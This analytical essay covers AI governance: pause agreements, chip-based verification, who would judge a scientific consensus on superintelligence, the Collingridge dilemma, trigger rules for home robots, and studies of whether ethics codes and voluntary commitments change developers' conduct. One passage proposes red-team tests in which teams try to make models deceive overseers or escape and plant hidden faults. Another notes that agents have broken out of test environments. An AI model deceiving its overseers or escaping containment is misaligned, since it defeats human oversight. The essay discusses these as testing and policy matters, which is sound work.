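Inspections that raise confidence above 60% would be enough in this second case. In a true prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if backed by a penalty, which here must be worth more than 2. Which case applies depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests he sees a payoff close to 10.

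Sinha describes a more elaborate model of this kind, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leading country pauses while the country behind it sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about incidents with Beijing could do more to slow development than export controls. Sinha complains that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing such evidence.

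A pause by one country or company alone is not expected to last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement that bound only those two countries might last a couple of years. The gaps between American companies are even smaller, rarely more than a few months according to Amodei, and Google released four Gemini 4 models in the weeks before Anthropic announced its delay.

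Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in the newsletter Zvi, asks whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he disagrees with supporters of a halt mostly about verification. If he would not, he must believe either that the benefits cannot wait or that companies can already build such systems safely, and he should defend that belief publicly.

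### Counting chips and measuring progress

Arms control has usually covered what outsiders can observe. Sinha recalls that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei compares his speed limit to SALT, the American–Soviet agreements on missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

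Scher and colleagues propose to count chips instead. Their draft agreement, which they offer as a practical version of the 2025 statement, would work in this way:

- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring.
- **Chips.** Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
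- **Inspection.** Inspectors have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, at least until the chips themselves can report what they are doing.
- **Research.** States forbid research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify.

The limit on chips fits the limit on training fairly well. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two years to reach 10²⁴. But they would pass 10²² in about a week, so a small hidden group could easily do work that should have had approval.

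The training limit is about a quarter of the number of operations the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train R1, a model from January 2025. Companies could keep using existing models but could not train new ones of that size. The limit might not be enough, because better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. The draft therefore restricts research as well, which is the hardest part to enforce because inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips.

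A milder slowdown needs a measure of progress. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI suggested one in November when it published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It is easy to calculate, but it reflects only the first stage of training. A model can become much better at hacking in later stages while its original perplexity stays the same. Companies would also be reporting on themselves, unless somebody inside could check the numbers.

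### Power for those who verify

Whoever does the checking gains power over the world's most valuable companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about how to align AI but does not discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and shut out newcomers. In 2025, Sacks similarly accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere.

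Sincerity does not rule out regulatory capture, because a rule can protect established companies whatever its drafters intended. Sinha gives a better reason to doubt that capture has already happened. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and a company does not usually capture a government that is punishing it, though a later administration may be friendlier.

The embedded evaluators are the clearest example of the problem. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank examiners work for a public authority, while an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators. Sacks adds that METR, a leading candidate for the work, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. A public body could remove much of this conflict of interest by appointing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on the industry.

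Proposals that would give regulators more power also carry more danger. A body that only keeps a register of incidents can embarrass a company but can't close it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an executive council that initially consisted of the United States and China would govern most of the world's AI chips. They concede that this creates some risk of authoritarian control, though they think the present course creates more. The rules would also slow countries such as India, which had no part in the race between the two leaders. These countries would be more likely to consent if they had seats on the council from the start.

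### What would count as a scientific consensus

The 2025 statement leaves open who would decide that scientists agree. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, criticised it for not explaining how a prohibition would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of shared opinion can motivate people to work out the details, as the Center for AI Safety reported. Scher and colleagues have since worked out details for the prohibition. The condition for lifting it is harder to leave for later, because signatories who disagree about that condition have agreed to different things.

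A survey of researchers would be a poor way to decide whether the conditions had been met, though it would be the simplest. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower figure, so under a majority rule somebody could claim that the field already considered the danger tolerable. If near-unanimity were required, a small group that never changed its mind could keep the prohibition in force forever.

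The choice of experts matters as much as the voting rule. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best but would profit from a favourable verdict, while many independent safety researchers chose their field because they were already worried. A standing panel could balance the two groups and exclude anyone with shares in an AI company. The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but its job is to summarise evidence, not to license technology.

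Such a panel should judge a particular system and the written case for its safety, since a vote on superintelligence in general would mostly reflect people's temperaments. The panel could require four-fifths of its members to agree, and it could publish dissenters' reasons. If the panel were deadlocked, the prohibition would stay, so the developer would bear the burden of proof. Russell wants developers to bear it because they themselves say that the technology might cause human extinction.

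Deciding what evidence should persuade the panel is much harder. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", but hardly any useful tool meets that standard. Ordinary tests are not enough either. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter as Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

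A stronger test would compare predictions with results. Before training each larger model, the developer would publish how it expected the model to behave and where its controls might fail. Independent teams would then try to make the model deceive its overseers or escape. They would also plant hidden faults in some models and see whether other researchers could find them. If the predictions held over several generations of models, scientists would have good reason to trust the methods behind them, but they would still have to extrapolate to superintelligence, because nobody can test a system before it exists.

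Where a prohibition begins therefore affects whether anyone could ever lift it. The 2025 statement would forbid only superintelligence, so researchers could go on learning from stronger models below that level, but they might reach it without noticing. The limit Scher and colleagues propose is much safer in that respect, but it would confine researchers to models no larger than those of 2025. They might learn a great deal about these models and still be unable to show that their methods work on more capable ones.

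The second condition, strong public support, is vague in a different way. The institute published a poll with its statement in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, since the 95% would include people who had no opinion. The poll also covered only one country, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger people everywhere. Votes in national parliaments would be a clearer test of consent, but a parliament might also vote to lift the ban because it believed a rival was about to do so.

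## Can a framework be set before capabilities are known?

A panel that licensed superintelligence would have to judge a machine before anyone had built it. Rules for home robots pose a milder version of the same problem, because buyers will find uses that no designer has thought of. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Some critics conclude that rules should wait until capabilities are known, but Collingridge thought waiting was as hopeless as trying to predict a technology's effects.

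### The Collingridge dilemma

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs Collingridge's argument in premises. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. People can prevent a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and are able to change the technology.
2. While the technology is young, they can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to justify doing so.
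3. Once the technology is mature, they can see its effects, but changing it has become slow and expensive.
4. They therefore never have the knowledge and the power at the same time.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution. By 1980 anyone could see the pollution, but whole cities depended on driving. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why people tend to learn a technology's effects only once it is hard to control. The effects become visible only as companies deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into the economy, which also makes people depend on it.

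The conclusion follows only if people can no longer change a technology by the time they understand its effects. Collingridge wrote more cautiously that control was "difficult, and not rarely impossible". Croy argues that many technologies are at a stage when people know something about their effects and can still change them. He compares the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, whose effects people could forecast far better. A humanoid robot resembles the electric car in this respect, because factories have used robot arms for decades and hospitals know how patients get hurt during lifts. A frontier model that may soon help design its own successor is closer to the car of 1908.

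Collingridge rejected forecasting as a solution and wanted people to make decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage is small and can be repaired quickly at little expense. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe some of the habits this requires, such as keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs, and relying on many small units rather than a few huge ones.

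Suppose a health ministry wants robots to help 20,000 people out of bed. It could sign a ten-year contract with one manufacturer and close its training colleges for carers. Or it could keep the colleges and rent 500 robots from three manufacturers for a year. Renting costs more per robot, because the ministry gives up the discount for a large order. But if the robots turn out to isolate their users, the ministry can send them back and still has carers to take over.

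Croy's main objection is that nobody can say early on how much of this flexibility is worth paying for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of the equipment to monitor it. A developer cannot spend its whole budget on flexibility, and when a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible plan may be better. Croy therefore wants some, but not necessarily all, of the alternatives under development to be easy to correct.

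His objection is decisive against anyone who claims to know nothing about the future. It is weaker against the ministry, which knows what its colleges cost each year and roughly what rebuilding them would cost. Genus and Stirling point to a different gap in Collingridge's remedy. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or give them real influence over decisions.

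### What people can foresee

The nature of computers supports the premise about foresight. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor called computers "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and connecting logical steps. Nobody can list all their uses beforehand. Each new use may create what Moor called a policy vacuum, in which people have choices that existing rules cover badly or not at all.

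Unclear concepts often make a policy vacuum harder to fill. Before lawmakers could protect computer programs, they had to decide whether a program was an idea that nobody owns, a text that copyright protects or a process that someone can patent. A robot that speaks in a dead woman's voice is similarly hard to classify. Lawmakers could treat it as a medical device, entertainment or impersonation, and each choice would lead to different rules.

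Moor expected the deepest effects to appear late, once computers had become part of an institution. For years, for example, computers only counted votes in elections. Then in 1984, American television networks used them to announce the winner of the presidential election while people in more than half the states were still voting. The issue shifted from how well computers count to what makes an election fair.

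Yet Moor's own forecasts suggest that this ignorance has limits. He expected executives to work from home and lose spontaneous contact with their colleagues, and he asked what would become of money in a cashless society. In 2006 Veruggio's contributors already worried about unpredictable behaviour from machine learning and wanted every robot to carry a black box. At about the same time, a South Korean ministry predicted a robot in every household by 2020. The predictions about problems have proved much more accurate than the ministry's date.

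Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, calls some ethical issues generic because they will arise in nearly every version of a technology. Engineers knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, whatever kind of reactor they built. Other issues depend on particular products and uses, and ethicists can find those only by forecasting.

Humanoids have generic issues too. A heavy machine that balances on two legs can fall on someone, and a home robot with cameras will record visitors without their consent. Brey prefers forecasting because it uncovers many more issues, though he admits that some forecasts will be wrong. In a companion paper on information technology, Brey (2012) analyses a technology in general, then the artifacts people make with it, and then their applications. Prediction probably gets harder at each step. Roboticists could have predicted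 decades ago that legged robots would fall and that household models would carry cameras, but hardly anyone would have predicted that a widower would ask one to imitate his wife's voice.

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, warns that ethicists who take anticipation too far start with a mere possibility ("if machines become independent agents") and end with an urgent duty ("then we must change the criminal law"), forgetting the "if" along the way. He objects that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures neglect the technology in front of them. Although he was writing about nanotechnology, the criminal law example is his. Ten years later, the European Parliament reasoned in much the same way about civil liability when it suggested the status of electronic persons.

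Two of the "ifs" that Nordmann listed, immortality and global abundance from molecular manufacturing, have not come about. But he also listed the fear that machines might read people's minds, and in 2023 researchers in Texas reconstructed the gist of stories from brain scans of people listening to them. Their method needed many hours of cooperation from each person, which made it impractical for spying. Even so, Colorado passed a law on the privacy of neural data the following year.

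Nordmann's comparison with climate change suggests a better way to judge a predicted future than whether it sounds incredible. He observes that when someone says the Netherlands will flood if present trends continue, people ask whether the trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them. A framework for AI should require the same evidence for the conditions its predictions depend on. The risks of humanoids falling and agents breaking out of test environments easily meet this standard, because both have already happened. Superintelligence is harder to judge, because experts disagree about the trend itself.

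The information ethicist Horner is even more sceptical and doubts that anyone can fill policy vacuums by anticipating them. One of his reasons is the "Oedipus effect", in which a forecast changes the events it describes. This is a good reason to distrust a sales forecast, but it is an odd objection to a warning, which is meant to change events. If manufacturers pad their robots' joints because somebody predicted crushed fingers, and no fingers are crushed, the prediction was wrong but useful. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, adds that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss. For example, a family can discuss whether a robot should ever imitate a dead relative without knowing when robots will be able to.

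In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2018) argue that a technology may change the values by which people judge it, so even someone who could forecast all its effects would not know what people will think of them. They studied online discussions about Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, and saw people working out new meanings of privacy. They propose a modest kind of anticipation that starts with what people say about a new device. The Chinese pilot that places care robots in at least 200 households for six months could provide such material if someone recorded what the families argued about.

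But a regulator should not simply adopt whatever view the families reach. Brey makes this point about a related method, which uses scenarios to predict how moral opinion will change. He objects that it predicts what people will accept, not what they ought to accept. Even if most families come to see a robot filming the bedroom as normal, the man being filmed may still have good reason to object.

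Leaded petrol shows that ignorance is not always the obstacle. Nobody in 1908 could have predicted it, but it went on sale in 1923, and at a government conference two years later doctors warned that lead from exhausts would slowly poison the public. Few drivers depended on it yet. The US government let sales continue because nobody had proved the harm, and it did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s the findings of one dominant expert, Robert Kehoe, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure to lead. The industry that made the additive had paid for much of his research. The dilemma leaves out cases like this one, in which the authorities had a credible warning and the power to act on it but required proof.

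### Remote updates and the cost of acting late

When Collingridge was writing, changing a product after its sale meant sending out mechanics. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the fix over the internet. A manufacturer of humanoid robots could likewise slow all its robots' arms overnight. This seems to seriously weaken the premise that late control is costly.

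Remote updates partly undermine the premise. Croy divides the burden of correcting a mistake into monitoring, the harm done before the correction, and the time the correction takes. Remote updates greatly reduce that time. They also make monitoring easier if the robots send back data, but somebody still has to recognise the problem in the data. Four months after Tesla's recall, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the remedy worked, because updated cars had continued to crash.

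Updates can also spread a fault. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A similar mistake could reach every lifting robot in a fleet on the same morning. Manufacturers can limit the damage by updating 1% of the robots first and waiting a week. Even a good update may cause trouble for regulators. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) expects that once general-purpose robots overcome their physical limitations, new abilities could spread through software faster than public institutions can adjust.

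In the imagined country with 100,000 care robots, an update cannot repair a weak joint or bring back the human carers. Updates also cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, and a bankrupt manufacturer may not send any. Genus and Stirling mention that Collingridge also saw competition as an obstacle, because rival firms may all try to perfect one design and stop exploring alternatives. If every manufacturer is working on two-legged robots, a regulator who later prefers wheeled ones will find no manufacturer ready to supply them.

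### Rules before, during or after development

On 25 March 2026, a panel discussed humanoid robots at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of the technology company Baidu, agreed that people should prepare for possible dangers, but he thought "we can start worrying only after the technology has been developed". He believed that if people worried any sooner, nobody would ever finish it. According to The Straits Times' *Are humans becoming data for robots?*, other Chinese executives on the panel also preferred small, rapid steps with governance alongside development, and thought the priority was to make the robots useful enough to sell.

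There is evidence for this view, though it also suits companies that want few restrictions while they look for customers. The panellists' estimates of when humanoids would reach mass adoption ranged from two years to ten. If insiders disagree by a factor of five, a rule that takes effect on a fixed date could easily come years too early or too late. Detailed rules about folding laundry would also waste effort while robots still struggle with stability and dexterity.

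The executives accepted some rules even though no one yet knows what the robots will be able to do. Shao Hao, who works on robotics at the phone manufacturer Vivo, explained that a robot may refuse an order to stab someone but still obey an order to hold a knife handle and move quickly to a certain spot. He concluded that emergency stops must be part of the hardware design from the start. Several panellists also agreed that humans must make the final decisions.

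Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister of New Zealand, wanted clear ethical frameworks and was especially concerned about data. Companies train humanoids on recordings of people's ordinary lives, and she wanted this done only with their consent. Data is a good example of something that needs a rule in advance, because once a company has trained a model on a recording of someone's kitchen, it is very hard to remove the recording, and asking permission then does little good.

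The opposite view is that rules should follow harm. Nordmann describes a respectable version, which he calls the virtue of patience. After some years of waiting for an ethical problem in nanotechnology, researchers found that certain nanoparticles might be toxic, and a useful debate about managing risk began. A rule written at that point addresses a real problem. Sacks also relies on correcting problems after they occur when he argues that liability already makes misaligned models expensive.

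Waiting for harm before making a rule is sensible when the harm is small, quick to appear and easy to trace. A robotic mower that ruins flower beds, for example, needs no special law. Waiting works badly if robots cause old people to slowly lose their visitors, because nobody will notice for years, and it does not work at all for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. The right time for a rule therefore depends more on the type of harm than on the age of the technology, and a framework can sensibly time its rules differently for each of these three types of harm, even for the same robot.

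Governing alongside development requires governments to keep up. Liu, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, calls the failure to do so governance lag and divides it into three parts:

- **Observational lag** is the time until the authorities can reliably see where robots are at work and which tasks they have taken over.
- **Institutional lag** is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as an enforceable duty or a formal review.
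- **Distributive lag** is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of help for the people affected.

Liu's main concern is work, and he argues that existing statistics leave out much of what matters. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure does not include which tasks the robots do. If a warehouse gives all its internal transport to robots and every worker keeps a job, but with fewer hours and a faster pace, the change will not appear in employment figures for some time.

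Under Liu's definition, public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the institutional lag, so China's December 2026 consultation on an ethics standard for humanoids did not end it for companion robots. If the standard arrives in mid-2028, the lag will have lasted about two years from the launch of UBTECH's U1. The binding measures on human-like AI interaction, however, took effect within weeks of that launch, because regulators had begun drafting them with chatbots in mind. These broad measures arrived in time for the U1, though regulators had probably not considered such a product.

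### Three frameworks from before the event

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers as proof that governments can act in time. In October 1995 states added a protocol to the 1980 convention on conventional weapons. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue nine years earlier, and the Red Cross had since gathered experts to study it. A Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale in 1995, and the US Army cancelled a laser of its own that autumn. No army is known to have blinded soldiers with these weapons on a large scale.

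The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Because the ban depends on a weapon's intended effect, its drafters did not need to predict how powerful lasers would become. They also had unusually favourable conditions, since no army depended on the weapons and the idea of deliberately blinding people disgusted almost everyone. The ban is also narrow. It allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily and does not cover blindness caused as a side effect of attacking an enemy's optical equipment.

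The laser ban is weaker evidence against Collingridge than campaigners suggest. Governments acted before the weapon was deployed, but working prototypes existed and doctors could describe exactly what it would do. This was the interval Croy describes, when people already know something about a technology and change is still easy. Humanoid robots for the home are in roughly that interval now. Brey (2017) still counted personal and service robots among technologies that had not yet produced many products or had much effect on society.

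The Asilomar AI Principles are a clearer example of a framework set before capabilities were known. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers, executives and ethicists to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and published 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants had supported. They concern AI in general, though one addresses autonomous weapons. The "capability caution" principle states that, because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

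This was good advice, since anyone who assumed in 2017 that computers were decades away from fluent conversation was proved wrong within six years. The participants also anticipated some of the main disputes of 2026. They wanted developers to cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety in a race, and they wanted strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. Amodei and the red-lines campaign later requested such controls in more detail.

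The principles also missed a good deal. None requires an AI system to disclose that it is a machine, and none mentions fake images and voices, emotional dependence on chatbots, or developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to use. Five months after the conference, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The omissions mostly concern particular products and uses, as one would expect from Brey's distinction.

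Another weakness of capability caution, unrelated to foresight, is that it calls for avoiding an assumption but gives nobody a task. Nordmann could fairly complain that if no capability may be ruled out, nobody knows which one to prepare for. A more useful version would require developers to build test environments that could contain a model considerably more capable than the one they expect. OpenAI could have applied that rule before July 2026 without knowing what its agents would do.

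The EU AI Act was first drafted with categories that did not fit general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as selecting job applicants. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, and the proposal had no rules for them. Such models already existed, since OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 the year before, but few people had expected how widely the public would use its successors. The drafters also had a conceptual problem of the kind Moor described, because they had to decide whether a model was a product or an ingredient of other products.

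The EU's member states began discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They agreed on a position in December 2022, the Parliament added its own rules for foundation models in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal that December. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. That is slow, but the EU would probably have taken longer without a draft law to amend.

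The EU amended the Act again in July 2026, delaying the duties on high-risk systems partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Liu gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment (originally August 2026) and August 2028 for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027). Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to correct, but this also makes it easy for legislators to postpone a law.

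### What it costs to wait

A regulator can compare acting now with waiting by estimating the cost of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that manufacturers sell 100,000 home humanoids a year, about as many as officials expected China to build in 2026. The robots collapse if their main battery fails, and the regulator could require a part that lets them sit down safely. The right part costs almost nothing extra if the factory fits it. If the regulator waits 18 months to learn more, 150,000 robots will be in use without the part, and retrofitting them at $500 each will cost $75 million.

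If the regulator acts now, the robots will be safe from the start, but it may choose a needlessly expensive remedy. It might demand a special brake in every joint when a small backup battery would have been enough. Suppose this mistake would cost $200 million, and let *p* be the chance of making it. Acting early is cheaper on average when

200*p* < 75, that is, when *p* < 0.375.

The regulator can therefore be quite unsure of its rule and still be right to adopt it, as long as the chance of a mistake is below 37.5%.

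So far the example leaves out people injured by falling robots during the wait. If sales are steady, an average of 75,000 unprotected robots are in use over the 18 months, or 112,500 robot-years. If there is one serious injury for every 10,000 robot-years, at $2 million each, waiting leads to about 11 injuries and costs another $22.5 million. The break-even chance rises to 97.5 ÷ 200, or about 49%.

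| Invented case | Cost of waiting | Cost of a mistaken early rule | Acting early is cheaper if the chance of a mistake is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofit only | $75 million | $200 million | 37.5% |
| Retrofit and injuries | $97.5 million | $200 million | 49% |
| Software fix at $5 per robot, no injuries | $0.75 million | $200 million | 0.4% |
| Software fix at $5 per robot, with injuries | $23.25 million | $200 million | 12% |
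| Retrofit only, with an early rule that is easy to reverse | $75 million | $100 million | 75% |

If a remote software update can fix the fault, the injuries are almost the only reason to hurry, and the regulator should be much surer of its rule before it acts early. It can act early with less certainty if the rule is easier to reverse. The regulator could make it easier to reverse by requiring a result, such as reaching the floor without striking anyone, and letting manufacturers choose the method. It could also have the rule lapse after two years unless somebody renews it.

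The example assumes that even the wrong remedy protects people. If the special brakes did not work, manufacturers would have to retrofit the robots anyway, and the break-even chance in the simplest case would fall from 37.5% to about 27% (75 ÷ 275). The regulator needs to judge only whether a mistake is more or less likely than the break-even chance, so it does not need an exact value for *p*, which Collingridge would say nobody can know for a truly new technology. That judgment is much easier when the break-even chance is 75% than when it is 12%.

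### Writing a trigger rule

A regulator that cannot yet tell whether a restriction is necessary can still decide what would make it necessary. Liu proposes such a rule for warehouses. A review would start if the operating hours of autonomous systems rose by more than 20% within a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also start if one company's platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a region. Liu says these thresholds are illustrative and untested.

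Suppose a warehouse's robot hours rise from 50,000 to 62,000 a year, or 24%, while its staff's hours on internal transport fall from 80,000 to 70,000, or 12.5%. Those changes start a review. But if the manager records 3,000 of the first year's transport hours as "quality checks", the fall is only from 77,000 to 70,000, about 9%, which is too small to start one. Liu therefore wants data that outsiders can audit and thresholds that regulators revise as they learn.

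A first attempt at a trigger rule for the humanoid in the bedroom might be: *If home robots begin to injure too many people, the authorities will restrict them.* Most people would agree with this rule, but nobody could apply it because it doesn't specify what to measure, what threshold triggers restrictions, or who must act.

The measurement has to come from someone with no reason to hide the result. Hospitals could report every admission after an accident with a robot, along with the robot's identity code. The register of codes would show how many robots of that model are in use. Manufacturers' reports would also be useful, but they would be a poor basis for a rule that can stop their sales.

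The threshold for acting is harder to set, because accidents happen by chance. Suppose a safe model seriously injures one person a year for every 10,000 robots, and a dangerous model injures three. With 50,000 robots in use, the regulator should expect five injuries a year from the safe model and 15 from the dangerous one. If it restricts any model that causes ten or more injuries in a year, it will restrict the safe model in about 3% of years and the dangerous one in about 93%. With only 5,000 robots, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 1.5, and a single accident is little help in telling the two models apart.

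Injury counts therefore distinguish the safe model from the dangerous one only when the fleet is already large, which is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. The regulator can tell them apart earlier by counting something more frequent, such as falls within a metre of a person. If such falls are 100 times as common as serious injuries, even 5,000 robots would produce 50 a year from the safe model and 150 from the dangerous one. This works only if near misses predict injuries, which the regulator would have to check as injuries occurred.

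The AI Act has a working trigger for software. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and must then assess and reduce the model's risks. The measurement is simple but only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's R1 was among the strongest models of its time, yet it fell below the threshold because it used only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission can use other criteria to designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

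Someone also has to be obliged to act. Companies have written triggers for themselves, as in Anthropic's scaling policy, but a company can rewrite its own rule when the threshold comes close. A public rule should name an authority, a deadline and a consequence. The finished version for home robots might read: *If hospitals report ten or more serious injuries from one model within 12 months, at a rate of at least two per 10,000 robots in use, sales of that model stop after 14 days. The product-safety agency may allow them again only after it has published tests showing that the manufacturer has removed the cause.*

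This rule stops sales but leaves existing robots running, because their owners may have no other help getting out of bed. The agency would decide separately whether those robots need an update or a repair, and sales would stop without waiting for that decision. Officials under pressure from a large manufacturer may find it easy to postpone a ban, but under this rule the ban would already be in force, and they would have to lift it publicly, with their names listed beside the test results.

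## Do ethical frameworks change what developers do?

Unlike a rule that stops sales automatically, most ethical frameworks for AI depend on developers' goodwill, because nobody can enforce them. They matter only if developers act differently after reading or signing one.

### Many guidelines and one experiment

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, most published after 2016. They sorted the contents under 11 principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and organisations that used the same word often meant different things by it or applied it to different people.

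This count measures what organisations publicly endorsed, not what their engineers did afterwards. The number of policies has grown since then, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes progress in responsible AI as uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

The most direct test of a code's effect is an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body whose code of ethics dates from 1972. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the rest only that the company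 had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations drawn mostly from real dilemmas.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one situation, which resembled the Volkswagen scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

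With groups this small, however, a gap of less than about 19 percentage points on that question would not have been statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. The fictional company did not train staff in the code or punish anyone for breaking it. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments outside software in which codes reduced unethical choices and two in which they did not. Showing developers a code once probably does little.

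A more encouraging side result is that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 did. The researchers did not control who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, people may learn more from a case with a named company and a $30 billion bill than from a principle.

### Scoring companies against their own promises

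More recent studies look at companies. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers scored each company using what it had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13.3%.

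The companies did well on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Fourteen got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 made no such models and had nothing to mark. The average score for protecting model weights was either 17% or 23%. The paper gives both figures because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and gives it a full score in another.

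A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so publicly would score zero, so the study partly measures how much companies disclose. Its scoring is also lenient where the commitments are vague. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business, in which case those companies may have promised mostly what they would have done anyway.

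At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would find intolerable and what they would do if they reached them. Eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

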